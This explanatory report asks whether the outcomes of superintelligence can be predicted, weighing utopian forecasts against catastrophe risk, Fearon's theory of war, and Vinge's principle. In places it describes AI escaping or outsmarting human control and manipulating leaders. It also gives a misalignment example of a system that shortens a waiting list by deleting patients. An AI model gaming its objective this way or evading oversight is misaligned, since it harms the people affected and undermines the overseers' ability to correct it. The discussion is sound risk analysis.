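# Whether the outcomes of superintelligence can be predicted or judged improbable

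## What is claimed about superintelligence, and the terms used

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually every cognitive task. Nobody has built one. Some people who expect one think it would end disease, poverty and war. Others think it would end humanity, and others think nobody can foresee the result. They also disagree about what a reasonable person may believe about such a future.

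All of these positions appear in a short newspaper article by three physicists and a computer scientist. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek (2014) wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for the British newspaper The Independent while the science-fiction film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. They argued that people should take the film's premise seriously. They reasoned that everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence, so magnifying that intelligence could bring huge gains. Eradicating war, disease and poverty was high on their list of hopes. They thought that creating AI would matter more than anything people had done before, and that human history could end with it if nobody found a way to avoid the dangers.

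In the article, the four also admit that "we cannot predict what we might achieve" once AI tools magnify human intelligence. In context, this remark is only about what people might do with AI as a tool. Later, the four imagine AI acting against people by outsmarting financial markets, manipulating human leaders and developing weapons that nobody can understand. They write that AI's long-term impact depends on whether it "can be controlled at all". They describe outcomes that anyone would want and warn that disaster is possible if people fail to prepare, but they give no probability for either.

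*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter that all four signed, reused the sentence about prediction with a small change. It calls the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable" and leaves out war. This is a weak claim that eradicating them is possible, whereas the newspaper article had only called it desirable. Nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter by the time it went to press, and signing did not commit them to any probability.

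Near the end of the newspaper article, Hawking and colleagues imagine a superior alien civilisation sending word that it will arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly reply "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", yet they thought people were doing more or less this about AI, since only a few non-profit institutes did serious research on the problem. The comparison supports preparation without assuming that the aliens are hostile. It fits AI only in part, because aliens would arrive with goals formed elsewhere, whereas engineers train AI systems, test them, and can decide not to finish them. People therefore have more evidence about a future superintelligence than about the aliens, and more influence over it, though how much more is a large part of the dispute.

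The idea is older than the article. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good wrote about the first "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, he added, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers now call the loop recursive self-improvement. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 of a "singularity", a point past which extrapolation fails, because people extrapolate from a history in which no mind was greater than a human one. (Vinge's principle, a more exact claim about the single actions of a smarter agent,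 grew out of this.)

### The terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how far the system must surpass humans. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* (2026) reports that there is no agreed technical threshold, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has spoken of AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, defines it only as an intellect beyond human capability. The news site Common Dreams includes self-improvement in the definition. The margin matters because overseeing a system slightly better than the best experts is a different task from overseeing one "1000x smarter", the figure that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, used in November 2026.

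In this report, "superintelligence" means a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually every cognitive task, whether or not it improves itself. Such a system would, for example, far surpass the best mathematicians, negotiators and biologists at their own work. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding term for a system that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks.

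President Trump has recently used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and his administration has followed him. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5, 2026. According to the law firm Bracewell, in *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's duties include acting against fraud that involves "SI" and taking over the work of an earlier Artificial Intelligence Task Force. These duties concern AI that exists today, so an official who talks about super intelligence may have no view on the machine that Good and Vinge described.

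A *catastrophic outcome* is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This includes cases in which nobody dies, such as one where people live in comfort but AI systems make every important decision and people can never regain control.

A *utopian outcome* is a lasting world in which disease, material want and war have largely ended. Some very hopeful forecasts do not go this far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years and bring abundance and a renaissance of democracy. All of that could happen while some wars continued.

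A large middle range lies between utopia and catastrophe. Hawking and colleagues mentioned one case from it, an economy with both great wealth and great dislocation. Another is a world where machines have cured cancer and governments use the same machines to watch their citizens. The border with catastrophe is not always sharp. A surveillance state that falls after thirty years belongs in the middle range, while one that nobody could ever end would arguably count as catastrophic. Because of this middle range, someone who gives catastrophe a 10% probability might give utopia only 15% and leave 75% for everything else.

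*Misalignment* is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. Suppose a hospital asks a system to shorten its waiting list and the system does so by deleting patients from it. This misalignment would not cause a catastrophe, because staff would notice the missing patients and repair the system. A catastrophe could happen without misalignment, for example if a perfectly obedient system helped someone build a biological weapon. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* (2026) reports a further concern from OpenAI, that even perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control".

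A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 20% in rain tomorrow would think 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A credence need not come from an observed frequency. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, though he has no series of past cases to count. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them happen. A season of forecasts is enough to check a weather forecaster's calibration, but nobody can yet check forecasts about superintelligence this way.

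### Three questions that people run together

Debates about superintelligence involve three questions: whether anyone will build it, what follows if someone does, and what a person may reasonably believe when the evidence settles neither. People often offer an answer to one as an answer to another.

In the exchange that followed a post by Wang on November 22, 2026, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies with the people who control the technology, Common Dreams reported. This answers the first question, and she could consistently add that a superintelligence would be deadly if one did come. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the view of some experts that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, but this prediction does not address the consequences. Wang's own doubts belong mostly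 to the second question. He wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people. He also criticised treating superintelligence as inevitable as lazy, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* (2026).

The third question concerns what people can imagine. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), described a future of widespread flourishing "at a level that is currently difficult to imagine". He presents this difficulty as part of the promise, though he added that the outcome is not guaranteed, while Wang treats a similar limit as a reason to doubt that people would stay in control. Both may be right about what they can picture, but being unable to picture an outcome does not by itself show how probable it is.

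The first two questions also call for different kinds of probability. A *conditional* probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true, and an *unconditional* probability makes no such assumption. Let B stand for "someone builds superintelligence by a given date" and C for "a catastrophic outcome follows". Suppose a person gives B a credence of 50%, and gives C a credence of 20% if B is true. Then

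P(B and C) = P(B) × P(C given B) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

She believes that catastrophe is 20% likely if someone builds superintelligence, which makes the overall chance of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence 10%. Catastrophe could also happen in other ways. If she thinks it is 2% likely when nobody builds superintelligence by the date, she must add 0.5 × 0.02, or 1%, for a total of 11%.

Because of this, two people can give the same probability of catastrophe but disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Suppose one is certain that superintelligence will arrive and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it does. The other sees a 20% chance that it will arrive and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does. Both have an overall estimate of 10%. If they learn that a laboratory is sure to succeed, the first has no reason to change this estimate, but the second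 must raise it to 50%. A published estimate that leaves out the condition, or the date, is therefore hard to compare with any other.

The conditional figure can depend on what people do. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their systems, and on whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. He rejected the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. His view is compatible with stating a probability. The 20% in the example could be an average of 5% if the builders take care and 35% if they do not, with each equally likely. A law that guaranteed care would lower the figure to 5% without anyone learning anything new about the machines.

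Amodei and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagree about how low the risk from careful builders can be. Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that carelessness makes things worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but not that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. He considers even the standard Anthropic aspires to "woefully inadequate". On his view, the 5% in the example would be far too low, and a law that enforced current best practice would reduce the risk much less than calculated there.

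### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Some of the people who want to build superintelligence now speak of it as a matter for the coming months. Wang wrote his post days after an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. The proof has not yet been verified. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. On the same day, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He did not attribute the delay to any incident, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence outright. The White House has so far relied on a voluntary accord, under which AI companies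 are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and convene an independent oversight committee by January 31, 2027. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape human control and maintains that nobody can slow its development.

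## How superintelligence is supposed to end disease, scarcity and war

A law that delays superintelligence also delays any good the technology could do. How much good that is depends on whether better thinking leads to inventions, and whether those inventions reach people and change how they live. A vaccine, for example, needs a clever designer, but it also needs volunteers for a trial, a factory, a regulator's approval and people willing to take it.

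### Disease

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how AI could defeat most diseases. It describes the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Such a system can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

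This is a lower bar than superintelligence, because each copy only has to be better than the best people, not vastly better. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, includes the objection that the essay doesn't explain why progress would stop near the level of top humans. Amodei does expect powerful AI to build still better AI, but he thinks this would matter less than people imagine, because things other than intelligence would soon limit scientific progress.

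Amodei borrows from economics the idea that adding more of one input helps little when another is in short supply. For example, another pilot adds nothing to an air force that has run out of planes. He applies this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how quickly. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence and lists five things that can keep them low.

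The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The third is complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so if the errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise add only about ten days of useful prediction. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. The fifth is physical law, the only limit Amodei treats as absolute. He expects AI to find ways around the others over time, for example by developing cell cultures that can replace slow experiments on live animals.

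In biology, Amodei imagines AI doing the whole job of a biologist, not just analysing data that people have collected. He claims that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He gives three reasons to think that talent limits their number. The same few researchers often make several of them. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Finally, small, poorly funded projects produced many of them. Since most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, many researchers could pursue them at once.

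He guesses from this that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others, no matter how many copies of the AI are working.

The three reasons only partly support the guess. A researcher who succeeds repeatedly may have better equipment and students as well as more talent. In 1990, biologists knew of many odd features of bacteria and couldn't tell which would become a tool, so the CRISPR delay is easy to see only in hindsight. An AI in their position would also have had to test many features that led nowhere. It might have chosen better, but the essay gives no measurement of how much better.

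The results Amodei considers likely include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, preventing Alzheimer's, curing most mental illness and cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would drop by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% drop would take almost 150 years. Even if AI compressed a century of progress at that pace into a shorter period, the result would fall short of his cancer forecast.

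Amodei also expects the human lifespan to double, to about 150 years, but the evidence for this is weaker. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, mostly because fewer people died young, and preventing early deaths is a different task from slowing ageing. He acknowledges the difference but relies on the general trend, along with drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%.

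New treatments must still be tested and distributed after they are discovered. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. If a cancer drug adds a few months of life, researchers need thousands of patients to tell the effect from chance, whereas they can detect a cure in a small group. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Some inventions would make distribution easier, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine, which needs far less organisation than a drug that patients must take at every infection.

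Amodei's 2026 essays keep the forecast but put more weight on the obstacles. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, repeats the idea of a century of progress in a decade, but adds that fast progress in biology brings its own dangers, since an attempt to make people smarter might also make them less stable. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, points out that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. On that timetable, a drug that an AI designed in its third year of work would reach patients in the tenth or eleventh. Amodei predicts that AI will "jam or overload" the regulatory system unless governments reform it. He wants agencies to prepare to accept computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, and control groups assembled from existing data in place of some recruited patients.

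Amodei has also moved the starting date of his forecast. In 2024 he counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. In the September essay, where he promised cures for most major diseases, he counted them from the time of writing. He also asked companies in that essay to slow down, and *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that he thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The two forecasts agree only if powerful AI arrives very soon despite the slowdown.

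### Scarcity

It takes some twenty years to raise and train an engineer. Once someone has trained an AI that can do an engineer's work, another copy needs only a computer to run on. The standard formula that economists use for output shows why this matters:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7.

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the state of technology. The exponents are typical values. If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 23%, because there are not enough people to use the new machines. If machines can do people's work, investment raises both K and L. Doubling both doubles output, which pays for further doubling. AI that does research would also raise A. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring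 a century of technological progress in a decade.

Amodei's claims about economic growth have become broader. In 2024 he described 20% annual growth in poor countries as a "dream scenario", with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He thought this could raise sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a head to China's present income level in 5 to 10 years. Ten years of such growth would give about $12,000, close to China's level, but five years would give only about $5,000. In January 2026 he said the earlier essay had suggested sustained growth of 10–20% a year, and he did not limit this to poor countries.

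Growth on this scale requires every necessary step to speed up. Suppose a company takes 100 days to bring out a new product, 90 for design and 10 for a safety test. If AI makes the design instantaneous and the test takes as long as before, the company needs 10 days. The whole process runs ten times faster and no more, however intelligent the designer becomes. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the total speed-up is

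1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If p = 0.9 and the design stage becomes only ten times faster, the whole process becomes about 5.3 times faster. To make it a hundred times faster, the company would have to cut the test to one day.

A tenfold gain is still large. Amodei uses the same arithmetic to explain why machines can at first be good for workers, because when machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. He does not expect this phase to last, because developers find the gaps in what an AI can do and train the next model to fill them. The cap therefore depends on what machines still cannot do and on whether that remainder keeps shrinking.

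Software gives some evidence on how large the leftover part is today. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their work changed. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until a task is complete. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

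| Stage of the work | Output, as a multiple of what it was before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The developers wrote many times more code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They express this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless, and very high for two brands of petrol, so 0.25 is low. If the kind of formula they use gives both inputs equal weight and human effort stays fixed, even unlimited AI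 code would raise a stage's output by only 26%.

People's use of software rose even less than its production. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study is also a limited guide to superintelligence. It leaves out software that companies write for themselves, and it cautions that its numbers may not carry over to other fields. Most importantly, the tools left review largely to people. A system that could review and release software reliably would remove that bottleneck, but people would still have time for only so many apps.

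Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) addresses the physical bottlenecks. He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of the electricity that runs it. Robots would do the physical work that software cannot. He suggests that if people make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots could mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots, as well as the chip plants and data centres that AI needs. In terms of the example above, he expects the last 10% to speed up as well. The argument works only if robots can do every step. If people still have to maintain the machines in a chip plant, for example, the number of trained technicians limits how fast the rest can grow.

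Some goods would remain scarce even then. The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), called goods positional if their value depends on how much other people have. Only one runner can win a race, and only a tenth of students can be in the top tenth of the class. Similarly, robots can build any number of flats, but only a few can overlook Central Park. When other things become cheap, people have more money left to bid for these flats, so their prices may even rise. Material want could still end, since nobody needs a view of the park to be well fed and housed. But people would still compete for the goods that remained scarce, and those who already own the best land would gain from everybody else's new wealth.

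In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that the transition to superintelligence goes well and asks what would remain for people to do. He does not try to show that this outcome is likely, so the book is of limited use as evidence about the future. He imagines a world at "technological maturity", in which people have nearly every capability that physics allows. Machines do the paid work and could make much unpaid effort pointless. For example, someone who exercises for her health could take a pill instead. Bostrom considers competition for status as one reason people might keep working. He also points out that wealth per person lasts only if the population does not grow faster than resources. A trillion robots would not keep people rich if the number of people, or of digital minds with needs of their own, kept doubling.

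### War

Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would inherently favour peace, as he thinks it favours health, because human enemies, unlike diseases, can use AI too. He also doubted that wealth would be enough to bring peace, recalling that people at the start of the twentieth century believed they had put war behind them.

Whether superintelligence could end war depends on why wars happen. The political scientist James Fearon gave an influential account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is expensive, so both sides would usually do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division that fighting would produce. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. Country A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any agreement that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both at least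 as well off as a war would. Fearon discussed three explanations for why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

One is private information. A government knows more than its rival about its own weapons and determination, and it has a reason to exaggerate both to get a better deal. If A believes it has a 90% chance of winning, it will demand at least 80, which B will refuse. An AI system that accurately estimated the outcome of a war, and that both governments trusted, would bring their demands closer together. But AI can also help a state bluff and hide its forces. Some strengths are also hard to reveal without losing them. For example, a country that proves it can break into its rival's computer networks also shows the rival which vulnerability to fix.

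Another explanation for war is that some stakes are indivisible, such as a holy site that neither side will share. Fearon found this the least persuasive of the three explanations, because governments can usually offer money or a concession on another issue. Governments in a richer world would have more to offer, but greater wealth would not let two countries both lead in AI.

The third explanation is that governments cannot always bind themselves to a promise. Suppose the territory yields 10 a year for ten years, and that after the first year A will have a 90% chance of winning a war. If B fights now, it can expect 30, as before. If it waits, the most A can give it this year is the whole yield, 10. After that, A has no reason to give B anything, because B's 10% chance of winning the remaining 90 would be worth only 9, and B would lose 10 by fighting. B therefore attacks at once. Both would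 prefer an agreement that gave B 40 over the ten years, but B knows that A could break it after the first year.

In principle, an enforcer that no country could defy would solve this problem. A superintelligence might inspect weapons factories and data centres, detect any breach of a treaty and punish it. B in the example already predicts correctly what A will do, so prediction alone would not be enough. B needs assurance that A will be unable to do it.

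A race to build superintelligence could make the commitment problem much worse, because the expected shift in power is larger and faster than in the example. Amodei compares a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he adds that the leading country's AI could build better AI, so the country's lead might keep growing. He is not confident that nuclear weapons would still deter that country, since its AI might learn to find the submarines that carry them. A government that believes these claims about its rival has a reason to bomb or sabotage the rival's data centres while it still can, even if the claims are false.

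Amodei's own plan for peace has the same problem. In 2024 he proposed that democracies gain a clear lead in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that stop competing. But a country that stopped competing would have little power to insist on its share later, so it would have to trust the coalition, much as B would have to trust A. Amodei could answer that democracies have laws and voters that hold them to their promises, but a rival government may doubt that those voters would defend its interests.

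The two leading powers in AI show little sign of such trust. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese leader Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei wrote in January that he saw no way to enforce a halt on authoritarian countries. By September, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wanted democratic governments to seek cooperation with those countries where feasible, while recognising how hard it is to verify that they keep their commitments.

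### The scientific results of 2026

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would probably bring systems able to arrive at new insights. His prediction looks right for mathematics. In September OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and Alberto treats the solution as a sign of how fast the field is moving. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company said the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and so could the unverified proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

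These results support the claim that more intelligence can produce many more discoveries, but they come from mathematics, where most of Amodei's five limits hardly apply. Mathematicians do not have to wait for cells to grow, and they need no patients or regulator. Their slowest remaining step is checking, much like code review in the software study. Lean shortens this step, but biology has no equivalent because no program can certify that a drug is safe. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence about the thinking behind a cure but very little about the rest of the process.

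The best-known result in biology is harder to assess. On September 23, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the New York Times then asked how much credit the model deserved. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

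The dispute affects how far the case supports Amodei's forecast. If Claude found the system largely unaided, the case supports his picture of AI as a biologist in its own right. If Claude built on the group's findings, it may have shortened the last part of a long project whose earlier years went at the usual speed, and the calculation with the 100 days applies. Even if Claude did work largely unaided, the enzyme system would still have to be developed into a tool, and the tool into a treatment. Amodei's forecast requires about ten discoveries a year as important as CRISPR, up from one. A single enzyme cannot show whether that increase has begun, and biologists may not know for several years which discoveries of 2026 were that important.

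### Who would have to control the system

Each promise also depends on somebody being able and willing to direct the system towards it. For disease, the requirement is fairly modest. Amodei assumes an aligned AI, one that would not break laws or harm people to speed up its experiments, and says an unaligned one belongs in a discussion of risks. The owner also has to let researchers use the system and has to make the cures available. A company that only wanted to make money would often do both, since sick people and their governments pay for medicine. It would have less reason to develop a vaccine for people who cannot pay, so Amodei's hopes for the poorest countries also rely on philanthropy and public effort.

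Ending scarcity depends more on what the people in control choose to do. If AI can do all the work, most people lose the wages that now give them a share of growth, and their income depends on what the owners or the state choose to give them. Amodei warns of an economy stuck with "hypergrowth" and "hyper-inequality", and he proposes taxes on AI companies or on capital to pay for a basic income. Citizens would need enough political power to obtain those taxes. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he worries that they might not have it once governments no longer need their work, because that need has so far given ordinary people influence. Altman proposes solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available and keeping any one person, company or country from holding too much of it.

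This condition applies to Altman's own company as much as to any government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they own the data centres and have daily contact with millions of users. He concludes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of such a system, and that each needs checks on its power.

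Ending war requires more concentrated control than ending disease or scarcity. An enforcer that could hold the United States and China to a treaty would have to be stronger than either of them. If one of them owned it, the other would face the shift in power that makes waiting dangerous in Fearon's account. If both owned it, they would first have to agree on its instructions, and each would need proof that the other had not tampered with it. If nobody could overrule it, wars between states would end, but whether people still controlled their future would depend on what the enforcer did with its power, so the outcome could still count as catastrophic.

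## What can be predicted about an agent smarter than its observers

To predict whether an enforcer that nobody could overrule would keep the peace or abuse its power, people would have to predict the behavior of an agent smarter than they are. Only some kinds of prediction require them to be as smart as the agent, and the difference is easiest to see in chess.

### Forecasting the move and forecasting the winner

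In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. Its programmers did not know in advance which moves it would make. If they had, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves.

Vinge's principle generalises this. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI safety and related subjects, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, anyone who knows the basic strategies already plays perfectly, so no machine can find a better move.

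The principle applies to observers without a machine to help them. A person could in theory predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program on paper, as a reader objects in a comment under the Arbital article. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who spent one second on each would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play.

The principle also affects anyone who builds a smarter agent, including an AI system that designs its own successor, as in the loop that Good described. The builder has to approve the design without knowing what the new system will do in each situation, and so has to rely on more general knowledge of it. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, knew that it searched for moves that led to winning positions. From this, they could infer little about its next move but a lot about how the game would end. Arbital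 uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for being unsure of a smarter agent's next action while being fairly sure of the result it will bring about.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, published on Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares predicting a smarter agent to being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city. The passenger doesn't know which way her friend will turn at the next junction, but she is confident of arriving because she knows that he wants her to catch her flight and can find the way. Most predictions follow a process step by step, as when astronomers calculate a planet's path. The passenger can predict the outcome without predicting the steps, but she has to know the driver's goal and how capable he is.

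In one thought experiment, an observer watches Deep Blue play chess and, before each of its moves, assigns a probability to every legal move. Another machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. If she gives a certain knight move 30%, RandomBlue makes that move 30% of the time. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both machines, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

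Suppose that in every position the observer assigns a total probability of 5% to moves that look like blunders to her, in case Deep Blue sees something she has missed. If Deep Blue makes such a move, she concludes that it is probably better than it looks. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to her probabilities, makes such a move about once every 20 turns, and most of them really are blunders. Its chance of avoiding such moves for 40 turns is 0.95^40, about 13%. An apparent blunder therefore makes her more confident that Deep Blue will win and less confident that RandomBlue will.

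Good calibration on the moves would not help her tell the machines apart. White has 20 legal first moves. If she assigns each a 5% probability, exactly one in twenty will happen, so she is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about chess.

Her forecasts are not really consistent, because the moves of a game determine who wins it. If she had a probability for every possible sequence of moves, she could add up the probabilities of the sequences in which Deep Blue wins to get her probability that it wins. RandomBlue's sequences would have the same probabilities against the same opponent, so she would have to give it the same chance of winning.

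She avoids this conclusion only because she cannot do the sum over all possible move sequences. With about 30 legal moves in each position and 80 turns in a game, there are around 30^80, or 10^118, of them. Instead, she forecasts the moves from her own understanding of chess and the winner from what she knows about the machine. An observer with unlimited computing power could run through Deep Blue's program and know both. Vingean uncertainty therefore exists only for observers who cannot work out everything that follows from what they know, which includes all humans.

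The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts a number on the forecast of the winner. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. A spectator who knows only that the lead is 800 points can expect the stronger player to score about 99 points in a hundred games, and still have no idea how the first game will open.

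The forecast is this confident only when the gap is large. Deep Blue scored 0.58 points per game against Kasparov, which the formula gives for a lead of about 60 points. With a lead that small, a spectator would have been unsure of both the moves and the winner of any single game. Ratings are also calculated from past games, and there have been no contests between humanity and a superintelligence from which to calculate D. A superintelligence would by definition be far ahead in cognitive tasks, but a struggle for control of the world might not reward this lead as reliably as chess does.

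### Can anyone prove that a superintelligence is unpredictable?

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns Vinge's principle into a proof meant to show that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if its goals are known. It assumes the opposite, that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. This person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the assumption must be false.

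If the proof works, it rules out only predicting every decision correctly. Someone who predicted 999 of every 1,000 decisions would not contradict it. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance and that people can typically foresee a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between.

Researchers can already predict chess moves statistically. In *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan describes a model that calculates the probability of each move from the player's Elo rating and from how good the move is compared with the alternatives. When only one move avoids disaster, even a weak player can often predict what a grandmaster will do. But Regan's model needs a chess computer to judge how good the moves are. This approach would be much less useful in a field where people had no tool as good as the agent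 they were trying to predict.

The weakest step in the proof is the inference that anyone who can predict a decision is as smart as whoever made it. An engineer might predict a system's decisions by running a copy of it on an isolated computer, even if she could not reach any of them herself. With a year to think, she might also work out a decision that the system made in a second, but this would not make her its equal in a contest where both had to act quickly. Hindsight can also mislead, since a club player may find a grandmaster's sacrifice obvious once the grandmaster has explained it, though he would never have thought of it himself.

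An observer can also know a good deal about an answer without being able to produce it. Someone who asks a superintelligence for the prime factors of a 600-digit number may have no hope of finding them herself, but she knows that they must multiply to the original number, and an ordinary computer can check this at once.

Yampolskiy could exclude the engineer's methods by requiring her to make each prediction in advance, at the system's own speed and without tools. The proof would then be less relevant to real oversight, because engineers do have tools, including other AI systems, and can make a system wait. The proof also depends on what "smarter" means. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a later survey, classes the result as proven but not rigorous and marks the definition of "superhuman" as questionable.

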